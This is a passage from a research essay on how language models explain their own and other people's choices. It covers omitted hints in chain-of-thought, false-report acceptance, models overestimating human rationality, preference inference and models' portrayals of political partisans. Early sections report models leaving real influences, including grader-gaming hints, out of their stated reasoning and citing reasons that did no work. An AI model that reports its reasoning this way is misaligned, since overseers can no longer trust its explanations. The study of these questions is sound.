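The models' explanations are incomplete, but the omissions don't look like an effort to hide embarrassing influences. If they were, one would expect the models to hide the most improper of Young's hints, such as those that offered information the model should not have had or ways of gaming the grader. Instead, the models least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5 percent), followed by hints that appealed to someone else's opinion (53.9 percent). Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

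Planted hints are artificial, and *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for unmentioned influences on more ordinary decisions about hiring, loans and university admission. Its method changes one feature of an application at a time and identifies the features that alter the decision but aren't mentioned in the model's reasoning.

An explanation can also cite a factor that had no influence. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models questions such as which of two films had the director who died later. The models chose from several candidates and said what was missing from the profile of one they had rejected. In about 32 percent of specific complaints, the profile contained the supposedly missing fact.

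When a fact really was missing, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it and asked again. In one set of three models, this moved the choice to the rejected candidate more often than an irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57), so the stated reason seems to have mattered in some cases. A second set of three showed no clear effect. With six candidates, even an irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when Rastogi added it to the candidate the model had named than to one it had not mentioned.

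Wu tried a version of the swap on 15 models. Each model chose between two answers and gave its reasons, and the experimenter then thanked it for preferring the other one. Nine models accepted this false report in at most 1.5 percent of cases, and the other six in 4.1 to 33.0 percent. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 first criticized an answer as unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as focused and clear once the experimenter claimed the model had chosen it. Most models accepted the false report much less often than Wu's human participants did, but the models' original reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had the models state only a choice at first, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent, while six models still rejected nearly every false report.

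### Did models learn this from people who rationalize?

Lehr and colleagues argue that any human-like trait in a language model must come at least partly from the language it learned from. But a model can give false reasons for its outputs even if every writer in its training data gave their real reasons. Suppose every shopper who reviewed stockings had chosen them for the weave and said so. A model trained on those reviews would learn to give the weave as the reason for such choices. If the model favored whichever pair came last in a list, it would still cite the weave, and its explanation would be false.

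A textbook solution argues for an answer from the subject matter and does not report how its author came to believe it. A model that imitates textbooks will leave out a hint because the hint is not part of that argument. Asking for an explanation can also produce a reason that the model would not otherwise have given. In Rastogi's pilot, models named something missing from a rejected candidate in 20.8 percent of cases without being asked and in 72.5 percent when asked, while their accuracy stayed at about 68 percent.

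Training on human ratings is another possible cause. Raters see an explanation but usually not what produced the answer, so they may reward a convincing reason over a true one. They may also reward agreement. When Wu pressed the models to abandon a preference but did not misreport it, the median model gave way 91.4 percent of the time. Training that rewards only correct answers may have a similar effect without raters. Young describes an experiment from the 2025 study in which such training led a model to exploit hints more, though it mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2 percent of the time.

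Later training can also make explanations more accurate. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained models on one-word explanations that a separate method had linked to the models' actual decisions. The models' explanations improved on all three tasks and showed signs of improvement on unfamiliar ones. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) instead describes training that rewards a model for mentioning influential factors and leaving out the others. Such training could correct inaccurate explanations whatever their cause, so its success does not show what caused them.

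Comparing versions of one model from different stages of training would help. OLMo would be a good candidate because its developer publishes both the models and their training data. Researchers could give the hint test to the base model, which has had only pretraining, and to versions saved after training on instructions, on human preferences and on correct answers. A base model may not follow instructions, so every version should get the same worked examples instead. The comparison should include only questions on which all versions follow the hint, since training may change which hints work. Replacing the hint with an irrelevant sentence would show how often answers change anyway.

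If pretraining causes the omissions, the base model should already fail to mention hints about as often as the final version. If raters cause them, omissions should rise mainly after preference training. The researchers could also replace the textbook solutions in the worked examples with candid accounts of guessing or copying. If omissions then fell sharply in every version of the model, much of the problem would come from the kind of explanation it was imitating.

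Even if the base model often left out hints, that would not show that it had learned from people who rationalize, because honest text could have the same effect. To test this, researchers could train two copies of the base model on accounts of the same choices, taken from experiments that had established the causes. They would train one copy on accounts that name the real cause and the other on the presentable reasons that participants gave. If the second copy then left out more hints than the first, exposure to rationalizations would be a likely cause. Researchers could also ask both copies how many of the 500 public donors would have given in private, to see whether the same training changes how a model explains other people's behavior.

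## Do language models take people to be more rational than they are?

Experiments with gambles suggest that language models assume people act rationally, at least when the models reason before answering. An observer who assumes this can make someone's act seem more sensible than it was, as people do when they rationalize their own acts. For example, if someone picks up the wrong jar of jam by accident, the observer concludes that she likes that flavor.

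### Predicting gambles

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses choices13k, a dataset of people's choices between pairs of gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. A typical problem might offer a sure $5 or an even chance of $12 or nothing. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so the second option is worth $6 on average. In a classic model of rational choice, people always take the option with the higher expected value.

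The researchers gave five models from 2024 the 9,831 problems in which participants saw all the probabilities and learned how their choices turned out. The models had to predict which option a person would take. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated 0.94 with the expected-value rule, while people's real choices correlated only 0.48 with it. GPT-4o's predictions correlated about 0.61 with the real choices.

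GPT-4o predicted the option with the lower expected value in only about 3 percent of problems. The errors reported alongside the correlations suggest that this option was the more popular one in about 26 percent, so GPT-4o missed most of the cases in which the majority went against the rule. A good predictor asked about a single person should name the more popular option even if only 60 percent of people take it, which would make its predictions more uniform than people's behavior without any false belief about them. But that would not explain these misses, because in those cases GPT-4o named the less popular option.

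The models did not make this mistake when they answered immediately. GPT-4o's predictions then correlated only 0.28 with expected value and 0.48 with people's choices. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's immediate answers, and the best fit was a mixture in which the model mostly seemed to predict roughly rational choices but in a minority of cases ignored the probabilities altogether.

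The prompt's wording may have contributed to the result. It said that the person was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received," which encourages calculation. However, GPT-4o's predictions changed when the chooser was a monkey. Its reasoned predictions had a correlation with expected value of 0.96 to 0.97 for men and women of various ages, but 0.87 for the monkey. The monkey predictions also fitted the human data better, with a correlation of 0.63 compared with 0.53 to 0.55. GPT-4o can evidently predict less calculating behavior, but it still predicts too much calculation from people. Removing the phrase about maximizing dollars would show how much the wording matters.

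(One table in the paper's appendix gives a correlation of only 0.54 between GPT-4o's reasoned predictions and expected value. Two of its entries are identical to those in a neighboring table about human choices, so this may be a copying error.)

People who went against expected value may not have been irrational. Someone who takes the sure $5 may simply dislike risk. Under the payment rule in the prompt, participants also received a tenth of their winnings as a bonus but lost nothing when they lost a gamble. An even chance of winning or losing $20 has an expected value of zero, yet it would pay an average bonus of $1, compared with 20 cents for a sure $2. Some people may therefore have earned more by going against expected value. The experiment shows that GPT-4o expected people to follow expected value when they often don't, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title makes.

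### Inferring what people like

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse task, working out what people want from what they choose. They adapted a 2017 experiment by Jern and colleagues, in which participants ranked 47 choices between bags of candy by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy. Choosing a bag with only a black candy over a bag with four candies of other colors is strong evidence that the chooser likes black candy, while taking the only bag on offer is very weak evidence. A second version replaced the candies with electric shocks, so people were choosing what to avoid.

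Models could not rank 47 choices at once, so the researchers had them compare every pair, 1,081 in all, and built a ranking from the results. They compared these rankings with those of a rational observer, a formula that uses Bayes' rule to update an estimate of people's tastes, on the assumption that people usually choose the option they value more.

| Rankings compared | Candies | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
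| GPT-4o and people | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o and the closest rational observer | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| People and the closest rational observer | 0.98 | 0.93 |

GPT-4o produced these results with step-by-step reasoning. Without that reasoning, its correlation with people fell to 0.65 for candies and 0.51 for shocks. In the shock version, GPT-4o was closer to people than to any rational observer, which might mean that it uses some of the same shortcuts people do.

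Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have learned how people expect others to act, not how people do act. This conclusion is plausible, but it combines two quite different tasks. Nobody asked people to predict others' choices in the choices13k gambles, so we don't know whether they would have made GPT-4o's mistakes. The paper cites a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich that found people predict others' risky choices to be closer to expected value than their own choices are. That error is in the same direction as GPT-4o's, though it may be much smaller.

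The rankings also reveal little about how rational an observer takes people to be, because they show which choices the observer treats as stronger evidence of a preference, but not how strong the observer takes that evidence to be. An observer who thinks people constantly make mistakes when choosing and one who thinks they hardly ever do could both rank the choice of the black candy over four others near the top. The correlation of 0.97 therefore shows that GPT-4o and people rank the choices similarly, but not how much confidence either places in a single choice.

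### How a mistake becomes a preference

That confidence matters a great deal to a machine that acts on its inferences. Suppose a person prefers either A or B by one unit of value, and both are equally likely beforehand. She usually chooses what she prefers but sometimes slips, with

probability of choosing the preferred option = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

The number β measures how closely her choices follow her preferences. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she makes fewer mistakes. Because both preferences were equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule makes the probability that she prefers A after choosing it once equal to the probability that she chooses A if she prefers it. This is 0.73 if β = 1 and 0.95 if β = 3.

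Suppose that people have a β of 1 but a machine assumes 3. Out of 1,000 people who choose A, about 269 prefer B and chose A by mistake. The machine's estimate is only about 47, so it treats more than 200 mistakes as preferences. It also assigns a 95 percent probability to each person preferring A, which leaves little reason to check whether they meant to choose it.

Watching the same person for longer solves part of the problem. If she chooses A seven times out of ten, even an observer who assumes a β of 1 can be 98 percent sure that she prefers A. But a machine that also has to estimate how strongly she prefers it can still go wrong. In the long run, someone with a β of 1 and a preference of one unit chooses A 73 percent of the time. A machine that assumes a β of 3 would infer from those choices that she prefers A by only a third of a unit. It would attribute her errors to a weak preference,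 and might give up something she cares about for a small gain elsewhere. Her choices reveal only the product of β and the strength of her preference, which is a simple case of a general result that Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

Systematic influences are worse, because they don't average out. Suppose she prefers B by one unit, but the store displays A prominently enough to give it a two-unit advantage. With a β of 1, she will choose A 73 percent of the time. The more of her choices a machine observes without accounting for the display, the higher the probability it will assign to her preferring A. Lowering the assumed β slows this down but doesn't prevent it. To avoid this error, the machine has to attribute some of her choices to the situation, as the observers of assigned essays had to do.

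### Errors that human raters share

Developers often judge a model by whether people agree with its answers. GPT-4o would easily pass that test on the candy task, but the experiment had only other people's rankings to compare with, not correct answers. Suppose human raters, like the machine in the example, behave as if β were 3. If a model reports a 0.73 chance that someone prefers A, they will find the estimate too uncertain, while 0.95 will seem right to them. Training on their ratings would then push the model toward the same error, and hiring more raters would not help, because they all err in the same direction.

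In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) makes a related argument that when experts find a model's explanation of a person's choice plausible, this is evidence that the model can write plausible explanations, but not that it has identified what produced the choice. Experts could also be convinced by a system that only made up reasons after the fact. Wang asks researchers to state what an explanation should get right, such as which features the person attended to, and then look for evidence that would distinguish a correct explanation from one that is only convincing.

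Liu and colleagues could detect the error in the gambling experiment because they had a record of what thousands of people chose. Developers can also train models on such records, as *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) does with choices13k. To check inferred preferences in a similar way, researchers would need to know the choosers' tastes from another source. They could let people taste all the candies and choose repeatedly without time pressure, then have them choose once in a hurry. Other people and models would see only the hurried choice and estimate how likely it was to be a mistake. Comparing these estimates with the actual rate of mistakes would show whether people and models share the error and how large it is.

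### Do the predictions and the inferences fit together?

Liu and colleagues suggest that models use one consistent picture of human decision-making both to predict choices and to interpret them. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly on the May 2024 version of GPT-4o in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. Theory of mind is the ability to understand behavior in terms of beliefs and desires. Muchovej and colleagues define it as a causal model of how mental states produce actions, which should work in unfamiliar settings and should allow both predicting actions from mental states and inferring mental states from actions.

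In their first setting, a character wants fruit and can open a box beside him or walk about 50 steps to a basket. He can't see inside either, but he has beliefs about what they contain, and he may like apples, oranges or both. The researchers tested all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. GPT-4o's predictions best matched a set of rules that combined desires, beliefs and effort. The test was easy, though, because those rules predict the nearby box in 85 percent of cases.

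The second setting has the same logical structure. A character at a foreign film festival can see a film that starts in five minutes or one that starts in 90, and has beliefs about which is an action film and which is a romance. If GPT-4o used the same model of people in both settings, its answers in one should predict its answers in the other. Its predictions of what the character would do correlated only 0.48 across the two settings. Its inferences about what he believed correlated 0.78, but those about what he wanted correlated 0.18.

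Muchovej and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o would predict an action from the beliefs and desires it had inferred from that action. It did not do so reliably in either setting. This is like explaining that Jason crossed the room because he wanted an orange, then predicting that he would stay where he was when told that he wanted one.

Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the inconsistency. First, waiting another 85 minutes for a film is a bigger burden than walking 50 steps, so a sensible observer might answer somewhat differently. Second, the researchers took GPT-4o's probabilities for an immediate answer, without step-by-step reasoning. On Liu and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o was much less rational and less like people when it answered this way, so reasoning might bring its predictions and inferences closer together. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to perform similarly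 but tested only GPT-4o.

If the inconsistency is real, no single value of β describes GPT-4o's assumptions about people, because the value would depend on the setting and on whether the model is predicting choices or inferring desires. Training a model to predict choices more accurately might then leave its inferences about desires unchanged, so developers who want a machine to learn what people value would have to test those inferences separately.

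### Newer models

Several groups have since studied how newer models gamble on their own behalf. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) offered models a choice between a gamble and a sure option. The table shows how often some of those models took the gamble.

| Model | Gamble worth more | Gamble worth less | Equal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 54% | 57% |
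| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% | 32% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97% | 9% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 6% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 3% | 28% |

GPT-5.2 followed expected value almost perfectly. When the two options had the same expected value, it usually chose the sure one, which shows mild risk aversion.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on variations of three choices between gambles. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with an agent that maximizes its expected payoff. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 had correlations below 0.5. People's correlation was only 0.14, probably because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend not to maximize expected payoff. No leading model resembled people closely, and the highest correlation with them was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

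Neither experiment had the models predict what people would do. A model that maximizes its own expected payoff could still predict that people won't. In 2024, when Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason and choose as if it were a participant, its choices had a correlation of 0.93 with expected value, almost the same as the correlation for its predictions of other people. Running newer models on the original prediction task, with new gambles, would show whether their predictions also follow expected value.

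Newer models are less strictly rational when there is no obvious sum to calculate. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. The average model chose the premium version more than twice as often when the purchase was described as a treat or an upgrade rather than a routine replacement. People's choices shift in the same direction. According to the theory of human choice they were testing, people shift because they start to care more about quality and less about price. Only 26 percent of model-description combinations showed both changes. A model can therefore reproduce a human inconsistency without weighing the options in the way the theory describes, so its own choices are a poor guide to what it has learned about people.

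### Possible causes

Liu and colleagues suggest that models may overestimate people's rationality because they learn from edited text. Authors and editors remove mistakes and faulty logic from books, news articles and blog posts, so a model trained on this text may learn a flattering picture of how people think. This would be another distortion in the written record, like the missing accounts of habits and of gifts made under pressure. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

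The gap between GPT-4o's immediate and reasoned answers complicates this explanation. Its answers had a correlation of 0.28 with expected value when it responded immediately and 0.94 when it reasoned first. If the model had simply absorbed the belief that people are rational from its training text, its immediate answers should have reflected that belief too. Perhaps a model that reasons about two gambles calculates their expected values because most worked examples do so, and then gives the result as its prediction. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) makes a similar argument, that models retrieve classical solutions from their training text. People have to work out an answer with limited time and attention, and these limits cause them to depart from the classical solution.

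Training in mathematics could strengthen the habit. Ge and colleagues compared open models that share a base but differ in later training, such as the ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-7B and its mathematical version. The mathematical version's choices were far closer to those of the payoff maximizer. The comparison again covers only the models' own gambles, but a model that has learned to calculate its own choices may well do the same when asked about other people's.

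Later training in general has a less uniform effect. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pretrained models with versions their developers had tuned on instructions or human preferences. Each model predicted 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money. The pretrained version predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. People in these games retaliate, return favors and remember earlier offers. The researchers think tuning shifts a model toward behavior that raters approve of.

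The tuned version, however, won 62 of 90 comparisons on choices between lotteries and 57 of 71 on games played only once. In those games, tuned models' predictions were also closer to the Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning improves predictions where people come close to standard solutions like this one and worsens them where people don't. It is therefore hard to attribute GPT-4o's errors about gambles to tuning alone, because tuning mostly improved predictions about gambles. But the models Shapira and colleagues tested answered immediately, while the errors Liu and colleagues found appeared when models reasoned.

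An experiment could separate the effect of editing the training text from the effect of calculating expected value. Researchers could record people thinking aloud as they choose between gambles, then have editors turn the transcripts into tidy accounts. They would train one copy of a small model on the transcripts and another on the edited accounts, then test how both predict new choices, with and without step-by-step reasoning. If editing is the cause, the copy trained on transcripts should predict more mistakes under both conditions. If calculation is the cause, both copies' predictions should move toward expected value when they use step-by-step reasoning.

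## How do language models explain the views of political opponents?

An observer who assumes that people are rational still has to explain why they disagree about politics. People often conclude that the other side is irrational. Lee Ross, who named the fundamental attribution error, and his colleague Andrew Ward attributed this to naive realism, the belief that one sees the world as it is and that people who disagree must therefore be uninformed, irrational or biased. Nautilus' *Are You a Naive Realist?* describes a study in which students read questionnaires completed by their peers. The students thought that peers who agreed with them had reasoned their way to their views and that the others had made errors.

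A language model could learn from political writing to misjudge why people hold their views. It could also exaggerate what each side believes, which is a separate mistake. A model that places Republicans too far to the right on health insurance may still be correct about why they prefer private plans, so evidence that it exaggerates positions doesn't show that it misjudges motives.

### Exaggerating the distance between two sides

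*Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (Robinson, Keltner and colleagues, 1995) compared real political differences with the differences people expect. One of its studies used a 1986 incident in Howard Beach, New York, in which a car struck and killed Michael Griffith, a young Black man, as he fled from white pursuers. Stanford students (23 liberals, 20 conservatives and 16 in the political middle) read a summary of the case and rated statements about it, for example that the pursuers had deliberately chased Griffith into traffic. The researchers converted the ratings into a score from 0 (most hostile to Griffith) to 100 (most hostile to his pursuers). The students also predicted how the liberals and the conservatives would answer on average.

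| | Liberals' score | Conservatives' score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 63.2 | 54.2 | 8.9 |
| Predicted by liberals | 68.9 | 32.3 | 36.5 |
| Predicted by conservatives | 72.9 | 36.8 | 36.0 |
| Predicted by neutral students | 74.1 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

All three groups thought the gap was at least four times its real size, mostly because they misjudged conservatives. Even conservatives expected the average conservative to be more hostile to Griffith than any of the 20 conservatives actually was. The neutral students did no better than the partisans, so people can make this error without taking a side. A language model's lack of a party is therefore no reason to expect it to be accurate.

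The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much political ideology had influenced various people's judgments of the case. Liberals gave their own judgments 4.2 and conservatives gave theirs 3.7. When they rated liberals and conservatives in general, every group gave averages between 5.1 and 5.7. Students therefore thought ideology had influenced them less than it had influenced even their political allies.

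A study of views on abortion found a similar exaggeration. Members of campus groups rated their sympathy for the women in six stories, each of whom chose to have an abortion. Pro-choice members were 2.0 points more sympathetic than pro-life members, but they expected a gap of 3.3 points and pro-life members expected 3.7. But when other students judged whether restricting abortion would lead to more adoptions and more use of birth control, the two sides differed slightly more than either had predicted.

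These were small groups at one university, and the researchers treated the students' accounts of their own views as true, while acknowledging that the students may have been unable or unwilling to report them accurately. If conservatives toned down their answers about a racial killing, the real gap was larger than 8.9 points. Sherman, Nelson and Ross (2003) later applied the same idea to the debate over affirmative action, hypothesizing that its supporters and opponents have more in common than they recognize.

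### Love and hatred as motives

Two groups can agree about what each side does and still disagree about why. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans what motivates a party when it clashes with the other. Half judged their own party and half judged the other party. The possible motives included compassion for the party's own members, which the researchers counted as love, and dislike of the other party's members, which they counted as hate.

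The researchers also asked 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets into Israel. The American ratings run from 1 to 7, and the Israeli and Palestinian ratings run from 1 to 4.

| People judging | Own side: love / hate | Other side: love / hate |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | 4.47 / 3.63 | 3.53 / 4.56 |
| Israelis | 3.10 / 2.30 | 2.23 / 3.27 |
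| Palestinians | 3.34 / 3.29 | 2.77 / 3.45 |

Each group thought that love motivated its own side more than hate did, and that the reverse was true of its opponents, a pattern called the motive-attribution asymmetry. Palestinians rated the two motives nearly equal for their own side, while Israelis rated love much higher than hate for theirs.

A model could attribute one party's acts to love and the other's to hate. A test of whether the model prefers dispositional or situational explanations would miss this difference, because love and hate are both motives inside a person.

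Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency in people's answers, whether or not it is an error. Democrats' account of Republicans conflicts with Republicans' account of themselves, so at least one is wrong, but we can't tell which from the ratings. Republicans may flatter themselves, Democrats may be uncharitable, or both. One possible cause of the asymmetry is that people show affection mostly around their own side and anger mostly around opponents, so each side sees more of the other's anger.

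In another study, 331 partisans rated their own party and then the opposing one. The researchers told all of them that their answers would be compared with the opposing party's own, and offered a randomly chosen group a $12 bonus for judging the other party's motives accurately. People who weren't offered the bonus rated the other party's hate (5.27) above its love (3.89), while those who were offered it rated love (4.70) above hate (4.35).

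The reversal suggests that people can give a kinder account of their opponents when they have a reason to. But participants knew that accuracy meant matching what the other party said about itself, so a Democrat could win the money by guessing that Republicans would describe themselves as loving, while keeping a low opinion of their real motives. Two other results suggest that some people did reconsider. The bonus group was slightly more optimistic about a political agreement (3.52 against 3.14 out of 7) and less inclined to think that the other party's supporters could never change. However, they were not significantly more willing to negotiate.

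### Do models exaggerate what partisans believe?

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, asked six models to place the Democratic and Republican parties on ten political issues, using questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. The health insurance scale, for example, runs from 1 for a government plan to 7 for private insurance. Survey respondents had placed themselves on the same scales, and people had also placed the parties on them.

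The researchers measured exaggeration with a number, γ. For the Republican average, where higher numbers are the more Republican answers, the formula amounts to

predicted average = real Republican average + γ × (real Republican average − real Democratic average)

An accurate prediction has a γ of 0. Suppose Republicans actually average 4.5 on some issue and Democrats 3.5. A prediction with a γ of 0.44 would put Republicans at 4.94, and one with a γ of 1.66 would put them at 6.16. In the study, people's predictions had an average γ of 0.44. The models' averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, with GPT-4 at 0.89. All six models exaggerated more than people did on average, but predictions varied widely (the standard deviation was 1.16 for people and up to 2.19 for the models), so the Llama 3 result in particular is hard to distinguish from the human one.

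Another weakness of the comparison is that the models placed "the Democratic Party", while the real averages came from people who call themselves Democrats. A party's program may well be more extreme than its voters, so an accurate description of the program could still count as an exaggeration. This mismatch can't explain why the models gave more extreme answers than people who answered the same question, although the models' answers might have reflected politicians while people were thinking of their neighbors.

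Jeoung and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge a group by the traits that distinguish it from others. They give the example of red hair, which about 10 percent of people of Irish descent have, compared with less than 2 percent of people worldwide, so people think of it as typical of the Irish even though most don't have it. Similarly, a model could describe Republicans by answers that Democrats almost never give, even if few Republicans give them either.

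To see whether warnings help, the researchers used a second measure, κ, based on the answer that most distinguishes a model's Republicans from its Democrats. κ is the ratio of how often the model gives that answer for Republicans to how often it does for Democrats, divided by the share of real Republicans who give it. If a model gives an answer ten times as often for Republicans as for Democrats, and 20 percent of real Republicans give it, κ is 50. On the political survey, GPT-4's average κ was 115. It fell to 27 when the prompt explained the heuristic and to 33 when the prompt asked for reasons. The survey respondents' own answers had a κ of 18. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 averaged about 11 without any warning, and explaining the heuristic raised Llama 3's average to 17.

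So the two measures give different results for the newest models in the study, which exaggerate the parties' average positions but don't overuse their most distinctive answers. A lower κ also means that a model's portrayals of the two parties are less lopsided, but it doesn't guarantee that either is more accurate. All six models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

### A chatbot that was less wrong than Democrats

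A language model can exaggerate the views of a political party and still describe them more accurately than the people it talks to do. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, July 2026) reports five experiments in which partisans talked to chatbots playing a typical member of the other party. In one, 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans answered six questions about buying environmentally friendly products, on a scale from 1 to 5, and estimated how a typical member of the other party would answer.

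Republicans averaged 3.73, which is moderately supportive. Democrats underestimated their support by 1.49 standard deviations, so they thought the average Republican opposed green products. Republicans' estimates of Democrats were off by only 0.24 standard deviations. The researchers also gave the six questions to the chatbots, which were versions of GPT-4o with a short instruction and no scripted positions.

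| | Real average | Chatbot playing that party | Chatbot's error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.73 | 3.08 | 0.61 |
| Democrats | 4.15 | 4.58 | 0.56 |

Both chatbots were too extreme. They differed by 1.49 points, while the real parties differed by 0.42. In Jeoung and colleagues' terms, this gives a γ of about 1.5 for the Republican chatbot and 1.0 for the Democratic one, well within the range they found for older models. But the Republican chatbot was much closer to real Republicans than Democrats' estimates of them were.

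After ten minutes of conversation, the participants' estimates had improved by an average of 0.39 points on the five-point scale. Democrats improved more than Republicans, as expected given their larger initial errors. Republicans also became more accurate, even though the Democratic chatbot's error was larger than their own average error. Perhaps individual Republicans were wrong in different directions, so their errors partly canceled out in the average but each person could still improve.

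Participants also felt warmer toward the other party, by 4.3 points out of 100. In a later experiment with Democrats, most of this added warmth faded within a week. None of the six questions was about why Republicans hold their views, so the chatbot was shown to be relatively accurate only about their attitudes, and only on one topic, about which Democrats happened to be badly misinformed.

The two studies asked different questions of different people, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether people or models exaggerate more. Lira Luttges and colleagues had partisans estimate a typical opponent's attitudes, while Jeoung and colleagues used people's placements of a party. Whether a model corrects a user's picture of the other side depends on how wrong the user already was, so the same chatbot could help a misinformed Democrat but mislead someone who has many Republican friends.

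### Models that play a partisan

Political scientists have started using models to simulate survey respondents, including in surveys that ask what partisans think of each other. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model playing a Democrat answers as Democrats do or as outsiders imagine they do. The paper cites findings by Wang and others (2025) that models given only a demographic label tend to echo how outsiders talk about the group.

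To address this, the researchers gave the model a life story. A pretrained model answered open-ended interview questions about a person's life, and a second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or turned into code or other people's comments. The researchers generated about 40,000 of these interviews, matched the invented people to real survey respondents by characteristics such as age, education and party, and had models answer the survey questions as the invented people.

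The researchers compared the results with three surveys of real partisans. The first, by the Pew Research Center, asked how moral or intelligent people consider each party's members. The researchers calculated a hostility gap from the difference between a party's ratings of itself and its opponents' ratings of it. The second asked whether each party's members would subvert democracy to help their side. Here the gap is how much more willing a party seems to its opponents than to its own members. In the third, people guessed how the other party rated them, and the gap is how far their guesses exaggerated the real ratings.

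The table gives the Republican figures. Two columns are for Llama 3.1 70B, one of five pretrained models. It received a list of demographic facts in one and a long life story in the other. The last column is for a system in which GPT-4o wrote expert notes on each life story and then reasoned about each answer.

| Gap | Real people | Llama, demographic facts | Llama, life story | GPT-4o with expert notes |
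|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility | 1.61 | 0.23 | 1.02 | 1.49 |
| Expected subversion | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Exaggerated guesses about the other side's ratings | 1.18 | −0.77 | 1.01 | 0.41 |

With only demographic facts, the partisans Llama simulated were much too friendly. They even expected the other party to judge them more favorably than it did, while real partisans expect the opposite. Life stories corrected the direction of this error and most of its size, but did little to improve the results for expected subversion. Another model, Qwen2-72B, came close to the human figure for subversion (0.37) with life stories, but exaggerated the guesses almost fourfold with only demographic facts. Demographic facts alone can therefore lead a model to show either too much hostility or too little.

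GPT-4o's average hostility ratings look accurate, but the people it simulated were too alike. Dividing the hostility gap by the spread of the answers gives 2.3 for real Republicans and 3.8 for simulated ones, so GPT-4o's answers seem to have varied only a little more than half as much as real people's. It rarely called the other party "a lot more immoral", though some committed partisans do. A researcher who relied on it would conclude that nearly all Republicans dislike Democrats to the same moderate degree.

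Models can also express hostility without being given a life story. Kang and colleagues describe work by Hu and others (2025) in which models completed sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". The completions showed solidarity with the group called "we" and hostility to the group called "they", much as people's do.

### Simulating a bias and having one

Kang and colleagues count a model as more accurate when its answers are as unfair to the other party as those of real partisans. That is the right standard for a simulation, because someone who asks a model to answer as a typical Democrat wants to know what Democrats would say, including what they get wrong. On the questions about green products, a model simulating a Democrat should put the average Republican below the midpoint of 3, because Democrats do. But when a model gives its own estimate, the answer should be about 3.7, and 2.5 would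 be a mistake about Republicans even though it could be a good simulation of a Democrat.

Hostile answers about the other party from a simulated partisan are therefore not evidence that the model's own account of that party is hostile. A model that is scrupulously fair in its own voice may also simulate partisans poorly. Training a model never to describe anyone's opponents unfairly might make it useless for studying polarization.

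The distinction also matters when a machine uses simulated people to find out what a community wants. Better simulations of Republicans would give more accurate answers about what Republicans want, but better simulations of Democrats, asked the same question, would reproduce Democrats' misconceptions about Republicans more faithfully.

In conversation, role-play can be hard to separate from a model's ordinary answers. If a user writes "I'm a Democrat, and I can't understand why Republicans oppose this," the model may drift toward the answer a Democrat would give, even though the user hasn't asked it to play one. This could happen because such answers usually follow such questions in its training text, or because human raters rewarded agreement with the user. Researchers could check by asking the same question with no party mentioned, with the user's party mentioned, and with an instruction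 to answer as a member of that party. If mentioning the user's party moves the answer most of the way to the role-played one, the model is reproducing a partisan's bias without being asked to.

### Testing a model's own account of opponents' motives

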